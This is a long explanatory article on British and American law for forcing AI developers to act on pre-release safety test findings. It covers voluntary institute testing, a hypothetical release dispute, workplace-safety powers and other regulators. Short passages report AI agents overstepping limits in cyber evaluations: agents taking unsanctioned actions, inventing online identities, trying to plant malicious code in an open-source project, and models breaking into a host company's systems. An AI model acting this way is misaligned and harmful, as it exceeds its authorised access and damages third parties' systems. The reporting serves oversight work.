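# Enforcing AI safety requirements before release: legal powers, sanctions and the limits of existing regulators

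## What turns a safety recommendation into an enforceable requirement

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so no single use or sector defines it. The few companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers. Several of them let a government institute test their models before release, when a model first becomes available outside the company. The institute's staff look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, try to get round the developer's safeguards, and tell the developer what they would fix. In Britain and the United States this advice is a recommendation, and a developer that ignores it faces no legal consequence. A requirement is a legal duty, and if a developer breaches it, an authority can issue an order or impose a sanction.

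Most safety law covers a particular field or type of product, with one authority for medicines and another for workplaces, and general-purpose models fit badly into these categories. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), by 2022 the British government had directed existing regulators to govern AI at its point of use, while it avoided regulating the technology itself. Under that approach, the financial regulator oversees a bank's use of a chatbot, but no particular regulator is responsible for the training and release of the underlying model.

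The British government founded its testing institute, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Biden administration set up an American counterpart within the Commerce Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Leading developers signed voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. Britain's Labour government, which took office in 2024, promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In November 2026, however, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found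 in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### Two institutes that test but cannot compel

The government chose not to give AISI regulatory powers. The policy paper that launched it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations will not designate any system as "safe", and that it will hold no responsibility for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that three years later the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that two of the largest developers might stop sharing theirs. Developers therefore decide whether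 AISI tests their models and whether to act on the results.

The voluntary arrangement has still produced results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release; he defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. Many fixes presumably cost developers little, and developers have their own commercial reasons to make them. But voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ", in the words of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

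CAISI works under agreements with the companies. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives their purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A month later President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up a separate government assessment of models' hacking abilities. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.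 The White House completed the resulting framework in August, and it too is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

An institute without legal powers, such as CAISI, can still put pressure on a company by publishing what it finds. But CAISI has stopped making its safety reports public, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. The article also says that CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head.

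### A test case

Suppose a government institute tests a general-purpose model four weeks before its planned release. It finds that the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks are inadequate and recommends a fix that needs eight weeks. The developer declines to delay the release. Even if its engineers start on the fix at once, the model will be in use for four weeks with safeguards that the institute considers inadequate.

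This hypothetical case is deliberately difficult. When the dispute arises, nobody has been harmed and the developer has cooperated with the test, so an authority that wants to intervene cannot point to injury or concealment. It has 28 days and only a technical finding, which the developer disputes or considers tolerable.

### Six elements of an enforceable rule

To bind a developer, a rule must name who has to comply, say when the duty applies, and set a standard that can be tested. The regulator also needs the power to demand information, order changes, and impose sanctions on the company. If any of these is missing, the release will probably go ahead anyway.

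The duty-holder is the person or company that must obey the requirement. In the test case this is plainly the developer, but AI products come out of long supply chains. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study of what AI regulation could take from other sectors, lists deciding which company in the chain is responsible among the main problems for regulators. For example, a second firm may connect the model to tools and sell the result as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. If the law puts the duty on whoever sells the finished product, the company that trained the model and could repair its safeguards may have no duty at all. A law must also define which developers it covers, usually by computing power or revenue.

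The trigger determines when the duty starts to apply. Release is the obvious trigger, but it comes late. Under the American framework, officials ask participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Even if officials found a problem on the first day, a fix that took eight weeks would be ready almost four weeks after those partners were due to receive the model. Harm can also occur before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, as eWeek reported. A duty that begins at release does not cover such an event. It also does not cover internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, which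 may start well before outsiders get access.

It is hard to write a standard that can be tested. Two competent teams may disagree about whether the same results show "adequate safeguards". A rule could specify an outcome, for example that skilled testers with a fixed number of hours fail to obtain working help with an attack. Or it could specify a process, such as completing the tests that the developer committed to in its published safety plan. An outcome rule addresses the danger more directly, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded at AISI's launch that evaluations may be unable to establish the limits of a model's abilities or assure anyone that safeguards work. Compliance with a process is easier to check, but a developer can complete every step and still release a weakly protected model.

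The standard must also specify what is to be tested. AISI ran 122 cyber tests on agents in late July 2026 and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure their full abilities. A developer could fairly object that its ordinary customers never receive the model in that state. eWeek therefore asks whether a statutory test should cover the base model alone or an agent with its tools, credentials and network access. In the test case, the complaint is about the safeguards, so the institute has to test the model as customers will get it, with those safeguards on.

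A secret standard creates a further problem. The American order relies on a classified benchmark and does not publicly define the "covered frontier models" its framework applies to. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that no outsider can catch an error. This may be tolerable while participation is voluntary. Once an order to delay a release depends on the benchmark result, the developer will want to contest the order, and a court will want to know what the standard was.

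An information power is a legal power to demand documents, answers or access to a model. The test case assumes that AISI has access to the model, which developers currently give voluntarily. If Parliament made AISI's findings binding but left access voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result would have a good reason not to submit its model. Parliament therefore has to create the power to demand access before, or at the same time as, the power to act on test results.

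By enforcement, most people mean the power to order change. The strongest form of this power is a stop order, which a regulator, minister or court uses to delay, restrict or end the release or use of a model. In the test case, the order would have to delay release for at least four weeks, or allow release with the model's cyber abilities restricted until the fix is ready. It would also have to come within 28 days, which rules out any procedure that takes months.

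Finally, the requirement needs a sanction that is legally enforceable against the company and large enough to affect its decision. Enforcement is difficult for Britain because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes, most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. A fine does little against a company with no assets or staff in the country, but exclusion from the national market can work against any company that wants customers there. Size matters because a developer may release on schedule and pay the penalty if a four-week head start is worth more.

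The ten gaps that the Commons committee identified in British law involve many of the same elements. The lack of risk thresholds and of safety evidence before release are failures of the standard. Without statutory access or mandatory incident reporting, the state lacks information. Weak controls on internal deployment mean that the trigger comes too late. The committee lists the missing power to halt deployment as a separate gap, but none of its ten headings is specifically about penalties for defying an order. The closest is liability and redress, which mainly concerns people already harmed.

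### Before or after harm, by permission or by objection

Compensation claims and many prosecutions come after harm has occurred. The claimant or prosecutor then has to prove what happened and who caused it, which may be hard after a cyberattack if the attacker could have used any of several models. These powers can still influence a release decision if the company expects to be caught and to pay heavily. Using a power before harm occurs requires a judgement of risk based on test results, and the developer can always reply that the feared attack might never have happened.

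A safety requirement can sometimes be enforced after release. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, an authority with the right powers can have the service suspended a week after launch, before anyone has misused it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download, the authority loses that option at release because nobody can recall the copies. If such a model is due for release in four weeks and a safety fix would take eight, an authority that wants the fix must act before the release.

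Laws that let an authority act before harm occurs follow two designs, which differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. Under a permission regime, the product stays off the market. Medicines are the standard example, since a company may sell a drug only after the regulator has judged it safe and effective. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for a few products. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they can enter the market, as Biometric Update explains in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, although the duties for that group now start only in December 2027. Under an objection regime, the product can be sold unless the authority intervenes. American car safety law works this way. The government sets standards and crash-tests cars, but manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no approval to sell them. The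 authority steps in when it finds a defect.

Under a permission regime, the developer in the test case could not release on schedule unless the regulator had given its approval. Any delay by the regulator would also delay the release, which is why licensing appeals to some people. Under an objection regime, the release is lawful until somebody stops it. Within four weeks, officials would have to learn of the planned date, obtain the institute's finding, confirm that it meets the legal standard, hear the developer and issue the order. If they were slow, the model would be released. The Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to delay or prohibit deployment and to suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Those are powers to object, though the committee would combine them with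 mandatory safety assessments before high-risk systems are deployed.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a set of safety commitments at the White House, including a promise of internal and external security testing before release. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies from several countries went further. Each undertook to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Measured by the six elements, the two sets of commitments look like this:

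| Element | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Companies that chose to sign | Companies that chose to sign |
| Trigger | Before release | Before deployment and, where appropriate, during training |
| Testable standard | None: a promise to test, with no result that a model must reach | Thresholds that each company writes for itself |
| Information power | None | None |
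| Power to order change | None | None: the company promises to hold back its own model |
| Sanction | None in the commitments | None in the commitments |

The Seoul text comes closest to a rule on timing and on the standard, and it includes an explicit promise not to release, which many statutes lack. But it lacks all three elements that need a public authority. So does the White House accord of September 2026, and La Nación reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Smakman and Davies examined British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that voluntary schemes are no substitute for regulators with real enforcement powers.

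In the test case, a developer that had signed the Seoul commitments would compare the model's cyber risk with a threshold it had set itself. If it judged that the risk was below the threshold, it could release the model on schedule without breaking its promise, even if the institute disagreed. If it judged that the risk was above the threshold and released the model anyway, it would break its promise, but the commitments give nobody the power to stop it. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the evidence, they apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them.

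## Could a workplace safety regulator stop an AI release?

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has the kind of power that AISI lacks. Its inspectors can order a company to stop an activity at once, without waiting for an accident, and a company that disobeys commits a criminal offence. The power comes from the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which applies to nearly every employer in Great Britain, whatever technology it uses. But the Act is about injuries connected with work, and the danger in the test case is that somebody will use a model to break into computers.

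### The duties on employers and suppliers

The Act is meant to protect people at work and anyone else put at risk by that work. Section 2 requires every employer to look after the health, safety and welfare of its employees, which includes providing safe equipment, training and supervision. A developer owes this duty to laboratory staff who work beside AI-controlled robots. It probably also owes it to staff who read violent output all day, because the *General interpretation of Part I* counts any impairment of a person's mental condition as personal injury. But the section 2 duty does not cover most of the likely victims of a cyberattack, because they work for other employers.

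Section 3 protects those people by requiring an employer to run its business without exposing outsiders to risks to their health or safety. The section mentions no product or technology. The duty applies before release, while a company trains a model and while its own staff use it, so in principle it covers the period that a release-based law misses. A prosecutor does not have to show that anyone was harmed. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella bacteria in a cooling tower, although nobody had proved that the bacteria had reached the public.

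Section 6 covers anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work". They must make sure that the article is safe when a person at work uses it, carry out the necessary tests, tell customers how to use it safely, and inform them if a serious risk comes to light later. Designers and manufacturers must also do whatever research is necessary to discover risks and, as far as they reasonably can, remove them. On paper this is close to a duty to test a model before release. The duties don't cover risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but a developer that had AISI's written finding could hardly rely on that exception.

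### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

These duties require an employer to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Act does not define. Courts take its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when a roadway collapsed. The court weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk, so it must take the precaution if the two sides are roughly equal. Under section 40 of the Act, the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

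In the test case, the precaution is a four-week delay. The developer would weigh the lost revenue and a possible competitive disadvantage against the chance that somebody uses the model in an attack that injures people. It would probably add that attackers can use other models, so a delay would remove only part of the risk. A prosecutor would answer that the possible injuries are grave and that four weeks is a short time. Neither side could reliably estimate the probability of such an attack, and that uncertainty would hurt the developer's case more because the developer has the burden of proof.

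An advantage of the standard is that it can cover language models even though Parliament set it in 1974. HSE points out that most of the law it enforces sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so it applies regardless of the technology. The drawback is that neither the developer nor the inspector can look up what an adequate safeguard is. In older industries, approved codes of practice fill much of this gap. A company that does not follow a relevant code must show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE plans new guidance on AI for 2026/27, but its published programme mentions no code on the safeguards of general-purpose models.

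### Inspectors' powers and the two kinds of notice

Section 20 of the Act gives inspectors much stronger information powers than AISI has. They can enter premises, demand documents, and question anyone likely to know something relevant. That person must answer and sign a declaration that the answers are true, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. Inspectors can also bring anyone HSE has authorised, which could presumably include AISI's testers. Inspectors can test or take away any article they find that seems likely to cause danger.

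Inspectors may use these powers only to enforce health and safety law, so a general worry about cybercrime would not entitle them to demand a model. The drafters also had physical objects in mind. The power to test covers articles "found in any premises" that the inspector may enter, while a model's parameters may sit on servers in another country. An inspector could require staff in a London office to provide "facilities and assistance" with things under their control, which might include a login for the model, but the section does not mention remote access. HSE's *Evidence using s20 powers* advises inspectors who want information from a company's computer to ask for a printout in straightforward cases. HSE's *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers* says inspectors can also seize an article that they reasonably believe is a cause of imminent danger of serious injury and make it harmless,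 if necessary by destroying it. This power suits software even less, because destroying one copy of a model leaves the others intact.

An inspector serves a notice to make a company change what it does. *Served with a Prohibition Notice*, a guide by the law firm Gateley, describes the two kinds. An improvement notice gives the company a deadline for making changes, and a prohibition notice stops an activity until the company has dealt with the risk. The conditions for using them differ considerably.

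| | Improvement notice (section 21) | Prohibition notice (section 22) |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector must believe | The company is breaking safety law, or has broken it and will probably do so again | The activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury |
| Use before an activity starts | Only if there is already a breach | Yes, if the activity is likely to take place |
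| Earliest effect | After the period for an appeal, normally 21 days | Immediately, if the inspector so declares |
| Effect of an appeal | Suspends the notice until the tribunal decides | Notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it |

An improvement notice would be of little use in the test case. The inspector would have to identify a breach before the model was on the market. The developer would then have at least 21 of the 28 days to comply, and an appeal would suspend the notice until well after the release date.

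A prohibition notice suits the timetable much better. Section 22 covers activities that are "likely" to be carried on, a word Parliament substituted in 1987 for the narrower "about". An inspector who learned of AISI's finding on the 27th day could still serve a notice that evening. The inspector would have to allege only the risk, not a breach of the law, and could forbid the release until the developer had fixed the problem, however long that took. The developer could appeal to an employment tribunal, but the ban would normally stay in force in the meantime.

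### What a developer would risk by disobeying

Breaching either kind of notice, or any of the duties in sections 2, 3 and 6, is an offence under section 33 of the Act. The maximum penalty for each in the Crown Court is an unlimited fine, two years in prison or both, according to Schedule 3A. Under section 37, prosecutors can also charge a director who consented to a company's offence or whose neglect led to it. Magistrates can generally impose unlimited fines too for offences committed since March 2015, according to HSE's *Sentencing penalties*. Before then, the most they could fine a company for most of these offences was £20,000.

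In practice judges follow the Sentencing Council's guideline for England and Wales, which took effect in 2016. It sorts cases by the company's turnover, its culpability, and the seriousness and likelihood of the harm it risked. For companies in the top size band, which starts at a turnover of £50 million, the lowest range of fines is £3,000 to £60,000 and the highest is £2.6 million to £10 million. If a court found that the developer had deliberately broken the law and created a small risk of death, the starting point would be £1 million, in a range of £500,000 to £2.7 million. The judge could go higher if the release had exposed many people to the risk, or because the company's turnover was far above £50 million, as any leading developer's is.

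The guideline covers breaches of the employer's duties and of safety regulations, not defiance of a notice, so a judge in the test case would have more freedom in sentencing. But the published ranges for fines are small compared with the revenue from a major model launch. The threat to individual directors might influence the company's decision more.

### Which injuries count, and who causes them

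Section 22 requires a risk of serious personal injury. On any reading, this excludes a cyberattack that only steals money or data or takes a website offline, however large the loss. An attack on a hospital or a chemical plant could injure people, but AISI's finding in the test case is only that the safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks are inadequate. The inspector would need further evidence that the model gives real help with attacks that could injure people. This step would be easy for a model that helped people to make a biological weapon, because the feared harm is disease and death.

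Both kinds of misuse raise another difficulty. Under section 22, the risk must come from an activity that the recipient of the notice carries on or controls. The developer's activity is making a model available, and any injury depends on a stranger then choosing to commit a crime with it. The Act does not expressly exclude such risks. Employers already have to protect shop and hospital staff from violent members of the public, so another person's crime does not automatically end an employer's responsibility.

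But unlike a hospital, which can see who comes in, a developer may have millions of users it never meets. A tribunal might decide that section 3 concerns how a company conducts its work, and that other laws govern what customers later do with the product. It might equally decide that releasing a model with safeguards known to be weak is part of that conduct. No court appears to have ruled on this for an AI model. HSE could therefore argue that the Act covers dangerous misuse, but neither it nor AISI could count on winning.

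Accidents fit the Act better than misuse. If an AI agent controlled a crane and dropped its load on somebody, the injury would come directly from work. HSE would have an ordinary case against the company that used the crane and possibly another against the supplier. A prohibition notice could stop the company from using the agent on that site, but the model would remain available everywhere else.

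### A model as an "article for use at work"

The duty on designers and suppliers seems to reach the developer more directly, but it depends on definitions written for machinery. It applies to articles for use at work, meaning "plant" designed for people at work to use or operate, or a component of such plant. Plant "includes any machinery, equipment or appliance". Because the definition only says "includes", a court could in theory treat software as equipment. The argument is strongest for software inside an industrial robot, because that software is a component of a machine, and weaker for a general-purpose model that people reach through a web browser. The model could still qualify if many people also use it at home, because the definition covers plant that people at work use "whether exclusively or not".

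The Act also places duties on those who make or supply a "substance", but a substance has to be a solid, liquid, gas or vapour, and a model is none of these. "Supply" means sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase. A paid subscription to an online service might count as hire, though the comparison is strained, and publishing an open-weight model for free is none of the four. If a model counted as an article, the developer would still have duties as its designer, so the narrow meaning of supply matters more to a second company that only resells access.

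Section 6 could not cover the test case, even if a court read it generously, because it requires the article to be safe while a person *at work* sets, uses, cleans or maintains it. Under section 52, employees are at work only in the course of their employment, and self-employed people only during the time they devote to their work. The duty therefore does not cover an intruder who uses the model from a bedroom to attack a hospital. The section could still matter for agents that cause injury without anyone intending it, because the duty does cover an employee whose AI agent goes wrong during an office task.

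### Developers outside Great Britain

The Act covers Great Britain, and ministers have had to make separate orders to apply it elsewhere, such as on offshore installations. No order extends it to an office in California. This matters little for physical goods, because section 6 also imposes duties on importers. Under subsection 8A, a British firm that imports a dangerous machine is responsible for the foreign designer's work as if it were its own.

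An online model may have no importer, because the developer runs it in an American data centre and British customers send it questions over the internet. A British company that downloads an open-weight model and builds it into a product might count as an importer, if a model is an article, but a notice to that company would not affect the original release.

Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, is the developer most exposed to the Act. If managers there controlled a release, HSE could argue that they were carrying on the activity in Britain. A notice could perhaps stop an American company's London sales team from taking part in a launch. The parent company could still release the model worldwide, and the Act does not let HSE order websites or internet providers to block British users' access to it.

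An HSE inspector can serve a prohibition notice only if they actually believe that there is a risk of serious injury, and cannot use one to give AISI more time. A notice normally stays in force during an appeal, so even a legally doubtful one might delay a release in London by the four weeks that matter. But the developer would ask the tribunal for an urgent suspension, and if HSE lost, the ruling could make the Act harder to use in later cases that concerned real workplace dangers.

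### How HSE describes its own role

HSE does not claim authority over the release of general-purpose models. Its public statement on AI mentions AI that affects safety in the workplaces HSE oversees, and AI used to design, manufacture and supply workplace machinery and products. Employers who introduce AI that affects safety at work have to assess the risks, which should include cyber threats. For example, a factory that installs a chatbot to advise its control room should consider whether somebody could tamper with it.

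HSE defines a dutyholder as the person or organisation that creates the risk. This would allow a broader view, since a developer that releases a poorly protected model creates at least part of the risk. But HSE's research and planned work follow the narrower reading. According to Safety and Health magazine's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, an HSE report grouped about 250 cases of AI in the industries HSE regulates under maintenance, safety management, the control of equipment and the monitoring of workers. In March 2026, HSE's *Health and safety updates* carried a survey of engineers in critical infrastructure and process industries about their use of AI in safety decisions. Plans for 2026/27 include an evaluation of pesticide sprayers that use AI to identify their targets.

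There is little public evidence about HSE's expertise in AI. In its statement, HSE describes an internal group for sharing knowledge about AI and says it is "building our capability", but gives no number of specialists. The December 2025 version mentions AISI funding for a feasibility study on AI in the supply chains of net-zero technologies, and the newer version mentions AISI-supported research on AI in process safety. This work gives HSE useful experience of how AI behaves in dangerous plants, but not the experience needed to judge whether a frontier model's cyber safeguards will hold. In the test case, the inspector would therefore depend on AISI for nearly all the technical evidence, and would have to defend that evidence before a tribunal if the developer appealed.

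HSE might not be the right authority for the building. Section 18 of the Act lets ministers give local councils responsibility for enforcement, and under regulations from 1998 councils generally inspect offices. A developer's London office could therefore be the responsibility of a borough council whose inspectors spend most of their time on shops, warehouses and restaurants. Ministers can transfer the responsibility to HSE by regulations, so this obstacle is easier to remove than the others. But recent governments have tended to take specialist work away from HSE. Responsibility for nuclear sites passed to the Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2014, and building safety went to a new body in January 2026.

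### Safety cases for chemical plants, oil platforms and reactors

Parliament and ministers decided that general duties and notices were not enough for some industries. Before running a large chemical plant, an offshore oil platform or a nuclear reactor, a company must produce a safety case. In it, the company identifies what could go wrong and argues that its precautions are adequate. These rules work much like the permission regime for medicines, since the operator cannot start until it has dealt with the regulator.

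The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 cover sites that hold listed dangerous substances above set quantities. For chlorine, the stricter duties begin at 25 tonnes. An operator subject to these duties must submit a safety report before building the plant and again before starting operations, and must wait for the conclusions of HSE and the environmental regulator, which examine the report together. They must prohibit operation if the precautions are seriously deficient, whereas an inspector can choose whether to serve an ordinary prohibition notice.

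Offshore platforms came under a similar rule after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators be required to make the case for their own safety, and today nobody may run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The Act's ordinary enforcement provisions apply to both regimes, including many of the offences in section 33.

Nuclear operators need a licence for each site. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) describes how the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety, nuclear security and ordinary workplace safety there. One authority therefore oversees the whole operation. ONR attaches standard conditions to every licence, which require the operator to justify the safety of the plant at each stage of its life, from design to decommissioning, and to get permission for important steps.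 ONR can also direct the operator to shut down a plant or process.

All three regimes rely on knowing what the hazard is and where it is. An engineer can estimate how far the gas from 25 tonnes of chlorine would drift in a given wind, and count the homes within reach. The chlorine stays in its tanks unless something fails, and the operator controls the tanks. If the regulator orders a shutdown, the operator knows which valves to close. The regulator can also compare the operator's figures with decades of accidents and near misses at similar plants.

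A general-purpose model has no fixed location. The developer can run it in several data centres at once, and an open-weight model may be copied to thousands of other people's computers. There is also no single hazard to analyse, because the danger depends on who uses the model and which tools they connect to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that many AI risks come from how a specific system works in its setting, not from the base model's capabilities. On that view, it makes sense for HSE to focus on particular workplaces, even though this leaves the release decision to the developer. A law could set its threshold in computing power instead of tonnes, but computing power predicts what a model will help people do far less well than the quantity of chlorine predicts the size of an accident.

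Nuclear regulation has a partial answer to the problem of location. In generic design assessment, ONR examines a reactor design before anyone has applied to build it on a particular site. The assessment takes years, and the company still needs a site licence afterwards. A regulator could likewise examine a model without knowing who would use it. Judging the developer's argument would be harder. Reactor designers can support theirs with established physics and long operating records, while a model's developer would rely largely on evaluations, whose limits the government conceded at AISI's launch.

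## What other existing regulators can require, and when

HSE is one of many British authorities with some responsibility for AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have remits that touch on it. None of the 13 regulates only AI, and the model in the test case may fall outside all of their remits.

### Ten regulators compared

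Six British bodies come up most often besides HSE. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices and drugs. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) deals with competition and consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with financial firms, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) with consumer goods.

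In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) each regulate particular kinds of products.

| Regulator and main law | What triggers the power | Can it act before release? | Does it reach the model's developer? | Maximum penalty for a company |
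|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO: Data Protection Act 2018 | Use of personal data | Yes, if training or testing already breaks the law | Yes, if the developer uses personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ofcom: Online Safety Act 2023 | Running a user-to-user, search or pornography service | The service must assess risks before a significant change, but needs no approval | Only if the developer also runs such a service | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
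| MHRA: Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | A medical purpose given by the manufacturer | Yes; devices above the lowest risk class generally need outside certification | Only if the developer markets the model for a medical purpose | Unlimited fine in England and Wales |
| CMA: Competition Act 1998; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Anti-competitive conduct or unfair treatment of consumers | Rarely, for example over misleading advance advertising | Yes, for its own commercial conduct | 10% of worldwide turnover; for consumer breaches, £300,000 if that is higher |
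| FCA: Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Regulated financial business | Firms need authorisation, but models do not | Usually only the financial firm | No upper limit |
| OPSS: General Product Safety Regulations 2005 | An unsafe consumer product | Yes; it can suspend supply during safety checks | Only if the model counts as a product | £20,000 in the Crown Court |
| FTC: Federal Trade Commission Act 1914 | Unfair or deceptive commercial practices | In principle, through a court | Yes | Usually nothing for a first breach; $10,000 for each violation of an order or rule |
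| FDA: Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act 1938 | Intended medical use | Yes, for most devices of moderate or high risk | Only if the developer intends a medical use | Civil penalty of $15,000 per device violation, up to $1 million per proceeding |
| CPSC: Consumer Product Safety Act 1972 | A hazardous consumer product | Some standards apply before sale; most action follows it | Only if the developer makes a product or component | $100,000 per violation, up to $15 million for a related series |
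| NHTSA: Vehicle Safety Act 1966 | A defect in a vehicle or its equipment, or a breach of a safety standard | Standards apply before sale, but vehicles need no approval | Only if the developer makes vehicle equipment | $21,000 per violation, up to $105 million for a related series |

The American figures are the base amounts in the statutes, which agencies raise for inflation. By 2025 the FTC's figure had passed $53,000 per violation. Several of these laws also allow prison sentences for individuals.

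A high maximum penalty does not help in the test case if the regulator has no power over the developer. The FCA can fine a bank without limit for treating customers badly with an AI system, but a developer that only sells the bank access to a model is usually not an authorised firm. However, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the financial regulators can then make rules for the services it provides to the sector. Those rules could require a developer to keep a model reliable for banks, but they would not naturally cover a criminal's use of the same model from a private account.

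Under the product safety regulations, an authority that reasonably suspects a breach can suspend supply for as long as it needs to organise safety checks, whereas an HSE inspector must already believe that there is a risk of serious injury. If the developer disputed a test result with 28 days left, a suspension notice would give officials the time they need. But the regulations protect the health and safety of people who encounter consumer products, and it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. Even if it does, the authority would have to treat a criminal's use of the model as a foreseeable use that makes the product dangerous.

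The powers of the CMA and the two American product regulators, the CPSC and NHTSA, apply less directly to the test case. If a developer advertised its safeguards to consumers as stronger than it knew them to be, the CMA could treat the advertisement as misleading, and since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies for this without going to court. The developer could resolve the problem by toning down the advertisement, without changing the safeguards. The CPSC could act against a toy whose built-in chatbot told children to do something dangerous, and NHTSA could order a recall of cars whose driving software failed to detect pedestrians. The toymaker or carmaker would have to fix the fault, but the underlying AI model would stay on sale to everyone else.

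### Medical devices: approval for a stated purpose

Medical device law has the strongest controls before sale of any law in the table. In both countries, software can be a medical device by itself, depending on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. The British regulations define that purpose by the label, the instructions and the promotional material. In American law, the test is whether the manufacturer intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA can infer that intention from how the company sells it.

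Suppose a company builds a program on top of a general-purpose model to find signs of cancer in chest scans. In Britain, the company states that purpose, and the regulations assign the program to a risk class. In the lowest class, the company can generally declare for itself that the program meets the rules. In higher classes, a private organisation approved by the MHRA examines the technical evidence and the company's quality controls before the program goes on sale. The company also registers the program with the MHRA and must report serious incidents once it is on sale.

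In the United States, a company must usually notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing a moderate-risk device and show that it is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on the market. A low- or moderate-risk device with no comparable predecessor can follow a separate route. A high-risk device needs full approval, normally with clinical evidence.

The stated purpose makes the testing manageable. The company can measure how many cancers the program misses and how often it raises a false alarm for particular groups of patients and types of scanner. A reviewer can compare those figures with radiologists' performance and decide whether they are good enough. Nobody has to test whether the underlying model can do other things, such as write malicious code, because the certificate covers only the reading of chest scans.

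If the developer updates the model, a device built with it may start to miss tumours that it used to find. The company that sells the device therefore has to control such changes, and a significant one may need a new review. The FDA can also approve a plan for specified future changes in advance. The company would probably want a contract that lets it keep using the version it tested. The legal duty stays with the company, and the developer does not become a device manufacturer merely because a customer has built a device with its model.

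Under the same definition, a developer that sells a general assistant and tells people not to use it for diagnosis has a good argument that the assistant is not a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. But regulators can disregard a disclaimer that contradicts the advertising. If the developer promoted the same assistant as a way to diagnose skin cancer, it would need to go through the process above, even if the model and its answers had not changed.

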